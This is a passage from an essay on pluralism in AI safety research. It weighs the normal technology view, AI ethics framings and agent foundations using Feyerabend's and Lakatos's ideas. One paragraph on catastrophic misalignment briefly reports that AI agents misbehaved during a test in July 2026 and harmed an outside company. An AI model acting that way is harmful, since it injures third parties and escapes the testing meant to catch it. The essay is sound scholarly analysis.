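In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a tool and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They contrast this with the superintelligence view, which treats AI as something like a new species that may soon outclass humans. The best-known recent version of that view is *AI 2027*, a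 scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published two weeks before the essay.

The thesis depends on distinguishing invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion, which people often conflate. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns methods into products. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process by which use spreads, often with changes to jobs, organizations and laws. Narayanan's slides, which share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the stages with programming. Language models are the method, an AI code editor is the product, the early adopters are individuals who make simple apps with it, and extreme personalization comes with later adaptation. AI produces benefits and harms only once people deploy it, so rapid invention need not mean rapid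 change.

Safety is one reason to expect slow diffusion. In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor helped list about fifty ways in which organizations predict people's behavior to make decisions about them, such as estimating who will commit a crime. Most of these systems use simple statistical methods that are decades old, because complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. A sepsis prediction tool made by the company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool was partly using the treatment to predict the disease.

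Organizations also change slowly. Electricity barely raised measured productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station opened. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which meant hiring and training workers differently.

The outside world also limits how fast AI can learn. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only hours of playing against itself to surpass every human at chess. The developers of self-driving cars also relied on repeated practice to improve them, but they needed more than two decades because they could not let unsafe cars practice freely on public roads. Much of the knowledge in a firm is tacit, so nobody has written it down for a model to learn.

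The forecast rests on diffusion, so progress in AI methods cannot refute it. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say that people who warmed to the thesis after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them may not have understood it, and that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more skeptical of it. A critic could complain about this as she did about agent foundations, since it protects the view from the evidence that people watch most closely. But Narayanan and Kapoor name evidence that would trouble them, such as rapid adoption in high-stakes work. They also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has disputed their reasoning about these limits.

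### Resilience and speculative risk

Slow diffusion does not protect anyone from attackers, who don't need to wait for an organization to redesign itself. Narayanan and Kapoor say so in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They explain that only their forecast about jobs depends on diffusion, and that their argument about misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders and on how well society prepares.

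They favor resilience, which means taking steps beforehand to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Phishing is a simple example. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, so training models to refuse will either block honest users or fail to stop dishonest ones. Email filters and browser warnings work better, and they work against human fraudsters too.

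They oppose nonproliferation, meaning policies that keep powerful AI in few hands, such as licenses to build it or bans on models that anyone can download. In their view, such policies delay its spread by a few months at most, because publicly available models are only a few months behind the best ones. The policies also concentrate the market, so a flaw in one model exposes everyone who depends on it.

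The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom the later essay replies, accepts the argument about jobs but rejects the one about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor had already acknowledged in their guide that this position is coherent. So the symmetry test has to assess the normal technology view's claims about jobs and safety separately, because evidence for one does not automatically support the other. For example, the forty years of slow electrification are very weak evidence about whether hospitals can withstand a cyberattack.

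Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They define a risk as speculative if further research could show that it was zero all along. For example, astronomers estimated in early 2025 that an asteroid had about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit if nobody intervened was already determined, and more measurements settled the question. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no observation is likely to show that it was zero all along.

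If a risk is speculative on this definition, that is a reason to study it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that research could show whether the assumptions behind catastrophic misalignment hold, and they resist basing drastic policy on those assumptions before it does. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that a risk is low priority because it is speculative. It also disputes that advanced AI will diffuse slowly and that people can control AI without aligning it.

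The essay's main reason for doubting such a catastrophe is that organizations test systems on small jobs before trusting them with large ones, so a system that took its instructions too literally would fail early. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 complicates this argument. The agents misbehaved during a test, as expected, but they harmed an outside company while the test was running.

### AI ethics framings

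The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, both proponents of AI ethics framings, object to the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), an imagined system that could do nearly any intellectual task, as well as to AI's present harms. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argue that seven movements motivate this goal: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace these movements to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that its discriminatory attitudes survive among people trying to build AGI, and that talk of safety and benefiting humanity helps companies avoid responsibility for harm to marginalized groups.

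The history is weak evidence against agent foundations itself, because we cannot tell whether a theorem about agents is useful from the origins of the ideas behind it. The history is more relevant to whose interests a small and socially narrow field is likely to overlook.

Gebru and Torres also argue that engineers cannot test AGI as they would test a system made for a defined task. Engineers can say what such a system should do and in what conditions, but nobody has specified what AGI is for. Shimi starts from a similar premise but looks for other ways of producing knowledge, while Gebru and Torres conclude that developers should build something else.

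In *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* (2023), an editorial in *Science*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson are less hostile to research on catastrophic risk. They object to letting technologists alone decide which risks count and which values a safe system should serve. They want AI safety research to cover institutions and power as well as models, because a machine that does what its owner intends may still be bad for everyone else.

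Narayanan and Kapoor, whose essay Lazar commented on in detail in draft, agree with much of this. They list discrimination, worsening labor conditions, inequality, mass surveillance and democratic backsliding among the risks that become "far more important" than catastrophe if AI is normal technology. But their conclusion depends on a forecast, which the AI ethics argument does not need. A faulty algorithm that denies someone welfare payments does the same harm whether AI takes five years or fifty to transform the economy.

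The two views can also disagree about the law. According to a legal review on Jotwell, the essay's normal technology argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation. A legislator who takes "normal" to mean that AI should be left alone would misread Narayanan and Kapoor and ignore the AI ethics researchers.

### Applying the premises to each view

The pluralist defense relies on four claims about agent foundations. The table asks whether each is also true of the two rivals.

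| Premise of the defense | Agent foundations | Normal technology view | AI ethics framings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Evidence about the future is sparse | Yes, for the machines it is meant for | Partly: adoption is measurable now, but the forecast covers decades | Mostly no for present harms; yes for where the pursuit of AGI will lead |
| 2. The view is underdeveloped | Yes | Yes as a view of AI, though it borrows from a mature literature on technology | No for bias and discrimination; partly for advanced AI |
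| 3. It contradicts a dominant view | In most of computer science, but less so among alignment researchers | Among people who expect superintelligence soon, but not among most economists | In AI companies that aim for AGI |
| 4. It could reveal evidence that others miss | Possibly, if its theories yield predictions | Yes, such as how intensively people use AI | Yes, such as error rates for particular groups |

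The normal technology view satisfies the premises about as well as agent foundations does. Narayanan and Kapoor state the premise about sparse evidence themselves. They say nobody can give well-founded probabilities of AI catastrophe, because there is no set of similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They also doubt that evidence will resolve the disagreement between the two camps.

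They can be accused of inconsistency, because they deny that past events can ground estimates of AI risk but use past technologies to predict how AI will spread. They can reply that general-purpose technologies have spread many times, while machines have never taken over. This reply is reasonable if AI is the same kind of technology as electricity and the internet, but proponents of the superintelligence view deny that it is.

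Narayanan and Kapoor call their 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology", "merely the initial articulation of our views". In their guide, they say they plan to finish a book in late 2026 and admit that the whole thesis might be wrong. They also say that the AI safety camp has much older intellectual roots, while scholarship on the normal technology view is only now taking shape. If a theory deserves more time because it is new, their account deserves it more than agent foundations does. But their account also has what Feyerabend would call better-developed auxiliary sciences than agent foundations has, because economists and historians have studied the diffusion of technology for decades.

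The strongest reason to protect a rival theory is that it may lead researchers to evidence they would otherwise miss, as the kinetic theory did with Brownian motion. The adoption of generative AI is a modest example. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study by Alexander Bick and colleagues, who found that 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024. By number of users, that is fast. But most users used it rarely, and it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of work hours. Those figures are now two years old, but the theory that slow changes in working habits hold AI back still gives people a reason to count hours. The example is weaker than Brownian motion because Einstein predicted a quantity before anyone had measured it, while Bick and colleagues had already measured both users and hours.

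Narayanan and Kapoor also think researchers know very little about how criminals and other attackers use AI in practice. The public database of AI incidents draws on news reports, so it contains what journalists considered newsworthy. Researchers who think the danger lies mainly in what models can do have less reason to study how attackers actually use them.

The guide on AI as Normal Technology describes the core of the thesis as a "very weak claim" and says many readers find it almost tautological. It identifies that core as a general account of how technology affects society, rather than any particular prediction. The weaker a claim is, the less evidence research on it can uncover, so someone who wants to protect the view for the evidence it could produce should protect the version that makes predictions.

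AI ethics researchers have a clearer example. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. The software looked accurate on average, but the error rate reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. The companies could have found this themselves just by sorting the results by skin type and sex. Buolamwini and Gebru sorted them that way because they wanted to know which people the software failed.

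AI ethics researchers already have results, so they rarely need others to be patient with them. They want a larger share of money and attention for present harms, and the pluralist defense gives no way to rank approaches. Welcoming them into the field therefore does not answer them. A pluralist would also have to justify speculative research's present share of the budget, and the shortage of evidence does not help justify it.

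### Which view is dominant

Proliferation favors different researchers depending on which view is already accepted. Narayanan and Kapoor think the superintelligence view has become so dominant in discussions of AI that people steeped in it may not know a coherent alternative exists. They also think many people hold some version of the normal technology view without having spelled it out. Both claims can be true because they are about different groups.

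The superintelligence view is the norm in and around the leading AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor complain in their guide that their position counts as skeptical only in the "Silicon Valley bubble". They have met people in charge of AI strategy in other industries who already held similar views but had begun to doubt themselves because of the hype. They also say they expect more dramatic effects on jobs than many economists who study the subject do.

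Universities are divided on AI risk. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), by Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, is a systematic review of the academic literature on AI safety. It covers mainly peer-reviewed research, sorted by the problems addressed, and reports a great deal of work on the practical failings of current systems, such as models that can be fooled by small, deliberate changes to their inputs. On this evidence, a typical academic who works on AI safety is not preparing for superintelligence. But much of the research on agent foundations appears on forums rather than in journals, so such a review will undercount it.

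Among academics who study existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, the balance is different. Cremer and Kemp (2021) report in *Democratising Risk* that in May 2021 two of Bostrom's papers, which supplied the field's standard definitions, had 1,046 citations between them, while a paper proposing a different framework had 24. Cremer and Kemp call the comparison imperfect, and Bostrom's papers were older, but no other framework had gained anything like the same influence.

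Governments have drawn on both views. American state legislators introduced about 700 AI bills in 2024, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe regulators as more concerned with how people use AI than with how companies develop it, which suits the normal technology view. But Cremer and Kemp point out that the UN Secretary-General included existential risk in a report on his vision for the future, and that Boris Johnson, as Britain's prime minister, cited the existential risk scholar Toby Ord. In their later essay, Narayanan and Kapoor worry about rumors that the American government will require AI companies to be licensed.

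So if an institution accepts proliferation, the work it should look for depends on what it already supports, not on who is right about AI. A foundation that already pays for many projects on superintelligence should then look for good work on the normal technology view, while a national science agency whose computer scientists mostly run experiments should look for good work on agent foundations.

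A view can also be rare in the population but dominant among the people who decide what research gets done. Cremer and Kemp call the moral ideas behind mainstream research on existential risk a "fringe position" and think that few people in the world accept them. But by December 2021 the foundation Open Philanthropy had granted $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of that work concerned existential risk. If the purpose of proliferation is to keep alternatives alive, funders' opinions matter most.

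### The case for pluralism on all sides

In May 2023, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge held a workshop on pluralism. The *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman et al., 2023) sets out what a group of the participants agreed on. Gideon Futerman of Oxford was the principal author, and eighteen people signed. The signatories say that they differ about methods, ethics, politics and what should count as evidence, and that they would all do better in a field with room for these differences.

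Their main reason is that evidence about existential risk is so thin that "no decisive case can be made for a single approach". Several different starting assumptions may be equally reasonable, so it is prudent to hedge by pursuing several lines of inquiry. They add that uncertain fields need creativity, which does better where people differ.

They also expect disagreement to produce ideas that no one would have reached alone. They warn the field against converging too early and do not promise that it will ever converge on a single truth. Their reasons are also political, since reducing existential risk often requires collective action. People with different theories can sometimes support the same measure, and this is easier if they already know one another. Their last reason is that they are unsure which ethical theory is best, and what counts as a catastrophe depends partly on what people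 value.

Only some of these reasons bear on agent foundations. The points about uncertainty and disagreement apply equally to it and its rivals. The political reason supports a broad coalition but has no bearing on whether any member's theory is worth developing. Moral uncertainty is a good reason to consult people with other values, though it doesn't help a researcher choose between two mathematical accounts of how an agent should reason.

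The signatories want the power to support different approaches to be spread across the community instead of held by a few people and funders, because no individual can represent enough points of view. This demands more than tolerance, and more than asking an existing funder to back a wider range of projects. A funder who pays for ten approaches still chooses all ten, and if she changes her mind, all ten may lose their funding at once.

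The signatories admit that this will take time and money, require influential people to give up some power, and cause more conflict. They also expect the field to agree on priorities more slowly. They want members to engage with one another's work, and say that respecting each other "at a distance" is not enough. Chang makes the same distinction between tolerant and interactive pluralism.

The signatories include people from both sides of the field's internal arguments. Anders Sandberg is a transhumanist who worked with Bostrom for many years at the Future of Humanity Institute. David Thorstad is a philosopher who has criticized common arguments for giving existential risk overwhelming priority. Narayanan, Kapoor, Gebru and Torres did not sign, though only people who had attended the workshop were eligible to.

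Even so, the *Statement* is an agreement among people who are concerned about existential risk. This resembles Shimi's requirement that everyone work on the same problem, but it is looser because the signatories allow different definitions of the problem. Some of them count threats to particular communities or ways of life as existential, and by that definition many AI ethics researchers already study existential risk. Narayanan and Kapoor would fit less easily, because they think the harms that worry them most are serious but unlikely to be existential. Commenters soon asked Futerman where the tolerance should end.

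### Cremer and Kemp's complaint about one dominant approach

Cremer and Kemp made a sharper version of this case two years earlier, from inside the same two institutes. They describe a "techno-utopian approach", which they regard as the original and most influential way of studying existential risk. Its adherents value the possibility of posthuman life, want as much well-being in the universe as possible, and think the far future matters overwhelmingly. They point out that under Bostrom's definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology. Most people would find it strange to class such a future with extinction by nuclear war.

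Cremer and Kemp also say that the approach affects what researchers recommend. In *The Precipice*, Ord names AI as the largest source of existential risk over the next century, but he recommends research on how to align AGI rather than a delay or halt to its development. They suspect that his recommendation reflects either a belief that the technology is inevitable or a wish to have it. Someone who cares less about a high-technology future might respond to the same risk by calling for a moratorium.

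They don't claim that unusual moral views are false. They write that "representativeness itself says nothing about" who is right, but argue that relying exclusively on one unusual view is dangerous when so much is uncertain. They want scholars to try a range of approaches and the public to have more say over policy. They also anticipate the reply that these scholars are only exploring ideas, and reject it because the scholars advise governments and are deliberately building their influence.

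Defenders of this view answer by distinguishing research on an idea from its influence on policy. If few people hold an idea, that is a poor reason to stop anyone from working on it, but a better reason to keep it from guiding governments. Agent foundations researchers may therefore keep proving theorems that interest very few people, but they need a further argument before a government should act on their predictions. AI ethics researchers also need one when they ask for laws, although they can often present evidence of harm to the people the law would cover.

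Cremer and Kemp are also critics, because they want existential risk research to meet higher standards, with precise definitions, openly stated assumptions, and risk assessments that other researchers can replicate. They doubt whether risks based on thought experiments deserve to be taken seriously. They also propose separating the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society from the scientific study of catastrophic and extinction risks. Agent foundations has no obvious place in this scheme, since it neither evaluates futures nor estimates the size of a risk.

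Their demands for diversity and for standards can therefore conflict. If evidence is too sparse to justify pursuing only one approach, it may also be too sparse for agent foundations to meet a strict standard of evidence, in which case a critic who enforces that standard will reduce the diversity she asked for. She can avoid this by applying her standards to risk estimates and advice to governments, and exempting mathematical work until somebody bases advice on it.

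### Whether the goals should vary too

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue in their review for a broader conception of AI safety. They worry that treating AI safety as the study of existential risk will keep away researchers who care about safety for other reasons and lead the public to misunderstand the field. They also worry that people who reject predictions of catastrophe may come to resist useful safety measures too. Their argument challenges the idea that safety researchers must all accept one problem. A researcher can make models harder to fool whether or not she thinks AI might kill everyone, and people who do think so can use her results.

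Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues extend the argument to AI research in general in *Stop Treating "AGI" as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025). They think the term AGI creates an illusion of consensus, because people who mean different things by it appear to agree. They also describe a "goal lottery", in which a research community may adopt a goal through luck or commercial incentives, regardless of its merits. They recommend more specific goals, several worthwhile goals at once, and a larger role for other disciplines and communities in choosing goals.

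Shimi trusts this level of variety least, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say little to answer his worry that researchers drift toward easy problems. They worry instead that everyone will work hard on a goal that nobody chose for good reasons. Shimi can accept that concern about AI research as a whole and still say that alignment researchers have a particular job to do.

### When critics use the same argument

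The critics reason about uncertainty in almost the same way as the defenders. Shimi says that no method has a privileged place, Futerman and colleagues say that no approach has decisive support, and both conclude that the field should develop many approaches. Both also draw on Currie, and the *Statement* cites Currie's work on creativity in the study of existential risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the related argument that AI research has herded around popular ideas and explored unfashionable ones too little, as when it sidelined neural networks for decades. They also cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analyzed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Narayanan and Kapoor use this evidence to explain why AI methods may improve more slowly than people expect, but agent foundations researchers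 could also use it to defend their own work.

A defender who accepts this reasoning from Shimi has no good reason to reject it from Cremer and Kemp. Likewise, if the critics ask for a wider range of approaches because nobody knows enough to choose one, agent foundations belongs in that range, and they cannot exclude it merely for lacking evidence. They can still object to its dominance, its share of funding or its influence on governments.

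Narayanan and Kapoor partly extend the argument from pursuing research to funding it. They call research funding an area where "compromise is healthy". They ask for more money for the questions that matter on their view, and for joint projects in which researchers from opposing camps test their disagreements. They do not ask funders to stop supporting work on catastrophic risk.

They are much less willing to compromise on policy, because the two views sometimes require opposite policies. A government can fund research on both views, but it has to choose whether to restrict a particular model or allow its open release. Releasing powerful models openly would help defenders and keep the market competitive if AI is normal technology, but it could put an uncontrollable system within everyone's reach if superintelligence is possible. Restricting them would reduce that danger but concentrate power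 in a few companies.

For this reason, they recommend starting with measures that help whichever view is right, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and reports of harmful incidents. They then suggest cautiously promoting open models, while staying ready to change course. Someone who expects superintelligence could not accept promoting open models as neutral, since a government cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

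## The view that protection must be earned by work

If uncertainty about AI justifies protecting every approach, it seems to justify protecting astrology too. Readers raised a version of this objection when Futerman posted the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who want to do as much good as they can. One reader complained that the statement named no particular views, and wanted a list of neglected ideas that deserve another look and a list of those that should stay neglected.

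A commenter whom Futerman addresses as John made the point more forcefully. If differences are a strength, he wrote, the field should recruit more homophobes, more Trump supporters and more people who want China to invade Taiwan. Since the authors obviously didn't want that, he argued, they valued some differences and not others, as everybody already does. He thought they had said nothing of substance until they gave criteria for choosing. He also suspected that they had an unstated criterion, and that "diversity" would turn out to mean more of what the political left already favors.

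Futerman denied the political charge but conceded the logical one. He wrote that "ultimately the tent has to stop somewhere", and that he didn't want racists, homophobes or ableists inside it. He also raised further difficulties himself, asking whether the field should admit people who believe that God will bring about the apocalypse, and how anyone should choose between two methods that disagree. But he would not draw the boundary himself. He thought a more pluralistic community would do this better over time than the signatories could by announcing one now.

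John was right that a principle this general needs a limit, but he overstated what follows from not having one. As another commenter pointed out, it can be fairly obvious that a field needs more of something before anybody knows how much more. A town with one doctor needs a second, whatever the ideal number is. This answers John about the field as a whole, but it doesn't help a funder decide whether the principle covers a particular applicant.

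Letting the community set the boundary doesn't help her either, because the people already inside will decide who else gets in. As an example of how this can go wrong, a commenter familiar with the Cambridge center that co-hosted the workshop said that some unorthodox groups there are more evangelical than others, so they crowd out the quieter ones and come to represent the whole center to outsiders. Futerman replied that spreading the power to fund research would help, though imperfectly.

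He did offer one criterion in passing. When a reader asked how a community that doesn't seek agreement could exclude racists, he answered that racism is unethical and also stops many people from taking part and doing good work. The second reason is about how members affect the inquiry, and it would hold even if their opinions were popular. It suggests another way to decide which views to protect, in which a view earns protection by how its supporters work on it.

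### Cranks and respectable thinkers

Feyerabend gave the classic statement of this idea in his 1964 essay "Realism and Instrumentalism". He distinguished cranks from respectable thinkers by the research they do after adopting a view, not by the content of their theories. A crank is content to defend his idea in its original, undeveloped form. He doesn't test it on the cases that seem to favor his opponents, and may not admit that these cases are a problem. A respectable thinker knows the objections and the general state of knowledge, and tries to develop his idea until it can cope with them.

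Feyerabend's example was someone who thinks Aristotle's physics deserves another chance. If this person only asserts that Aristotle was right, nobody else needs to take an interest. But if he starts building a new dynamics that takes account of modern astronomy and physics, his colleagues should be glad somebody has an unusual idea and not try to stop him in advance.

The distinction suits a pluralist because she can apply it without first deciding who is right. Tenacity allows a scientist to keep a theory that is in difficulty but does not specify what he should do in the meantime, which the 1964 passage describes.

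However, by Tsou's dating, Feyerabend still required scientific theories to be testable when he wrote this essay, so conduct was not his only standard. A defender of agent foundations who relies on the 1964 passage must therefore either accept the testability requirement too or explain why conduct alone should be enough.

Feyerabend also stressed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that nobody can tell a charlatan from a revolutionary except in hindsight. He had in mind Felix Ehrenhaft, a physicist he worked for as a student in Vienna. Many physicists dismissed Ehrenhaft as a charlatan after his long dispute with Robert Millikan over the charge of the electron, and Feyerabend and his fellow students had looked forward to exposing him as a fraud. In 1949 Feyerabend helped set up Ehrenhaft's experiments at a summer school in the Austrian village of Alpbach, and watched the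 leading theorists there ridicule the results as a *Dreckeffekt*, an effect of dirt. He later thought Galileo's opponents had behaved in much the same way.

A test of conduct can be useful even if only hindsight can show who was right, because it judges how someone works rather than whether his conclusions are true. Ehrenhaft brought his apparatus to his opponents and let them look at it, which is more than a crank does, and physicists still rejected his conclusions. The test would have protected him even though he was probably wrong. Anyone who adopts it has to accept some cases like his to avoid turning away a revolutionary.

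### Keeping a public record

Lakatos also thought a research program should have to show results. In his account, each program has a hard core of claims that its supporters refuse to give up, and auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. The program progresses if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true. It degenerates if its supporters only adjust it to accommodate what others have already discovered.

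Lakatos did not think scientists had to leave a degenerating program, because programs sometimes recover. In a 1971 essay he allowed them to stay as long as they didn't deny its poor results, and he wanted a public record of how each competing program was doing. His protection covered pursuit but not funding or publication. Scientists could continue working on a degenerating program, mostly in private, but he thought foundations should refuse them money and journal editors should refuse their papers.

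Feyerabend had objected a year earlier, in *Consolations for the Specialist*, that Lakatos's standard forbids nothing unless it has a time limit. This is a serious problem if Lakatos meant the standard to tell scientists when to quit. But a public record of a research programme's progress is useful even if it forbids nothing. Two funders can look at the same record and disagree about how long to wait, and a researcher choosing a career can see what she would be joining. Without a record, they have only the supporters' word that the programme is going well.

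Feyerabend could answer that the foundation's refusal to fund a program forbids it in practice. New programs usually start with a poor record, so a strict foundation will end the work that tenacity was supposed to save. This is a good objection to a single foundation with a single cutoff, but it is weaker if each funder announces a limit at the start, because researchers then know how long they have and can look for a more patient funder.

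### The defense of astrology

Feyerabend's later writings seem to abandon any such standard. In *Science in a Free Society* (1978), he defended astrology against a public statement condemning it, signed by 186 scientists, including eighteen Nobel laureates. He reported that some of the laureates declined BBC interviews because they had never studied astrology.

Ian James Kidd, a philosopher at the University of Nottingham, discusses this episode and a similar defense of telepathy and related claims in *Feyerabend, Pluralism, and Parapsychology*. Some philosophers think Feyerabend believed in these things, but Kidd finds nowhere that Feyerabend wrote this. Others think he only wanted to annoy people. A more charitable group, following Mill, thinks he defended unpopular views so that the majority would have to argue for its own. Kidd thinks this last reading is correct but incomplete.

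On Kidd's reading, Feyerabend was criticizing scientists. He would take a subject they despised and describe its methods and findings sympathetically. This usually showed that they knew nothing about it, that there was more to argue against than they had assumed, and that some of its methods had respectable precedents in the history of science. Kidd sums up Feyerabend's message to scientists as "live up to your own high intellectual standards." Feyerabend called his talk at a 1984 seminar on parapsychology in Zurich "What does it mean to be scientific?"

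Trubody's *Find Men* (2025) likewise takes Feyerabend's targets to be intellectuals who spoke with authority about things they hadn't looked into. Jamie Shaw's *Feyerabend and the Cranks* (Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, 2017) connects Feyerabend's defense of astrology with the 1964 distinction. On that reading, astrology's subject matter doesn't disqualify it, and what counts is how astrologers and their critics behave.

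Feyerabend's text supports this connection. In the same chapter he complained that modern astrologers had inherited some profound ideas but caricatured them, and used them to impress the ignorant rather than to do research. He had made the same charge against cranks fourteen years earlier, so he seems to have kept this part of his view after he stopped believing in a testable boundary around science.

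Feyerabend did not always meet the standard himself. Kidd notes that most of his material on parapsychology seems to have come from *Supernature*, a popular book by Lyall Watson, and that the sociologist Marcello Truzzi, who admired Feyerabend, thought he could have cited better studies.

If Kidd is right, the defense of astrology gives fringe claims very little support, because showing that a critic is ignorant provides no evidence for the view he criticized. But the defense does oblige critics to do some work before they dismiss a view in public. This applies to a computer scientist who calls agent foundations numerology after reading one blog post, and equally to an agent foundations researcher who dismisses the normal technology view as a failure to notice how fast AI is improving.

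Feyerabend objected because the laureates lent their authority to a judgment about horoscopes without having studied the subject. They would have done nothing wrong by having no opinion, since nobody can study everything.

### Four criteria

Taken together, the 1964 passage and Lakatos's scorekeeping suggest four things to look for in the people who work on a view.

1. They state its difficulties, including the ones that outsiders haven't noticed.
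2. They engage opponents by answering the best criticisms from people who reject the view, somewhere those people are likely to see the answer.
3. They change it under criticism, and say so when they do.
4. They say what would count against it, preferably before the evidence comes in.

Nobody has to meet these criteria just to think about Aristotle at home. Good conduct earns a researcher a claim on what other people provide, such as a referee's time, a place on a forum or part of a grant budget. It doesn't earn belief, and it isn't enough for policy influence, because a careful and honest researcher can still be wrong about what a government should do.

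One advantage of the criteria is that people outside a field can apply them. Futerman doubts that anyone should count as an expert on existential risk, given that the events in question have never happened. If that doubt is justified, no panel can judge which theories are correct, but a panel could still find out whether an applicant has answered her critics.

The normal technology view does well on most of these criteria. Narayanan and Kapoor answer named opponents at length, admit that they could be wrong, and name developments that would count against their view. They have also separated their argument about misuse from their forecast about diffusion, which is the kind of clarification criticism should produce.

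Their argument is vulnerable in how it relates the core of the thesis to its predictions. They call the core a very weak claim, so a failed prediction would not refute it. In Lakatos's terms, the predictions belong to the adjustable part of the program. Protecting the core is legitimate, since every program has a part that its supporters protect. But if a prediction fails and they then defend only the core, they should record the failure as a loss and not present the core as what they had meant all along.

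Results differ more within AI ethics. The audits of commercial face analysis that began with *Gender Shades* are close to a model of good conduct. Buolamwini and Gebru's claim would have failed if the software had made errors equally often for every group. In 2019 Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji retested the same three companies' software and reported that all three had reduced their errors on darker-skinned women, which weakened the original complaint against them. They also tested Amazon's software, which misclassified the gender of about 31 percent of darker-skinned women. Amazon objected that guessing someone's gender is a different task from recognizing a face, and Buolamwini published a reply.

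Gebru and Torres's thesis about the seven movements behind AGI is harder to assess in this way. The movements overlap in membership, but their members disagree about a great deal, including whether anyone should build AGI at all. It isn't clear how much disagreement a critic would have to find to show that the seven don't form a single bundle. This doesn't make the thesis false, but it means that Gebru's work on both isn't enough reason to credit the thesis with the audits' good record.

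### Where agent foundations does badly

Agent foundations does best on the first criterion. *Embedded Agency* mostly describes problems that Demski and Garrabrant could not solve, and such clear accounts of failure are rare in established sciences.

The field also has some results to put on a public record. The most impressive is logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016. They treated a reasoner's probabilities for unproved mathematical statements as prices in a betting market, and required that no trader using an efficiently computable strategy could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. They proved that an algorithm can meet this requirement. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, so the record should credit them with solving the problem only in principle.

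The evidence on engaging opponents is mixed. One case is functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI proposed in 2017. Most philosophers think a rational agent should consider what her particular act would cause, or what it would be evidence for. Yudkowsky and Soares think she should ask which output of her decision procedure would have the best results, given that other people may be predicting what that procedure does. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to reveal her ruinous secret unless she pays him one dollar. Under their theory, she should refuse if he is good at predicting her, because he would have left her alone if he had expected a refusal.

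Yudkowsky and Soares submitted a paper on the theory to a philosophy journal, as the criterion requires. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, one of the referees, later published his report. He thought the advice about blackmail was plainly bad, since a person who is already being blackmailed can no longer prevent it. He also thought the paper failed to define the theory precisely and neglected relevant existing work. He had recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it had already gone through one round and still had serious problems.

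This doesn't refute the theory, because intuitions about blackmail are part of the dispute, but it is poor evidence of change in response to criticism. A related paper by Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein did appear in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020, which shows that academic philosophers would consider the work when it was written for them.

Most agent foundations research never gets this far. It appears on forums, where the people who comment usually accept that the problem is real. John, the critic of the *Statement*, distrusts peer review. He thinks most published research is false and would sooner trust a report with paid expert reviewers. But he also thinks that another blog post on AI, unconnected to any established literature, adds little. Serious criticism can appear on forums, as Altair's exchange with an anonymous reader shows, but criticism there seldom comes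 from people who had no prior interest in the subject.

The field does worst on the fourth criterion. Altair has trouble thinking of an experiment that would be relevant to his work. Wentworth's acid test usefully specifies what success would look like, but he gives no test for failure. If a proposed True Name for agency turns out to be wrong, a researcher can always look for a better one, and he never has to conclude that none exists, however many fail. The recent proposal to try to prove the field's goal unreachable is the most promising remedy so far, but it is a single draft from outside the main program.

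A group could do better without running an experiment. It could name a concept it hopes to define, say which existing problem the definition should help with, and commit to reporting after three years whether it did. A group that failed wouldn't have to disband, but its funders would know. Agent foundations researchers have earned a hearing and some continued funding through their candor and a few good theorems, but without some commitment like this they have not earned indefinite patience.

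### Intelligent design in court

Pluralists face their hardest cases when supporters of a fringe claim use the pluralists' own argument. According to Scientific American's *Was Philosopher Paul Feyerabend Really Science's "Worst Enemy"?*, Feyerabend defended creationism as well as astrology, although he thought science vastly superior to other kinds of knowledge and feared only that it might become totalitarian. In 2005 a court heard the pluralist argument made in earnest.

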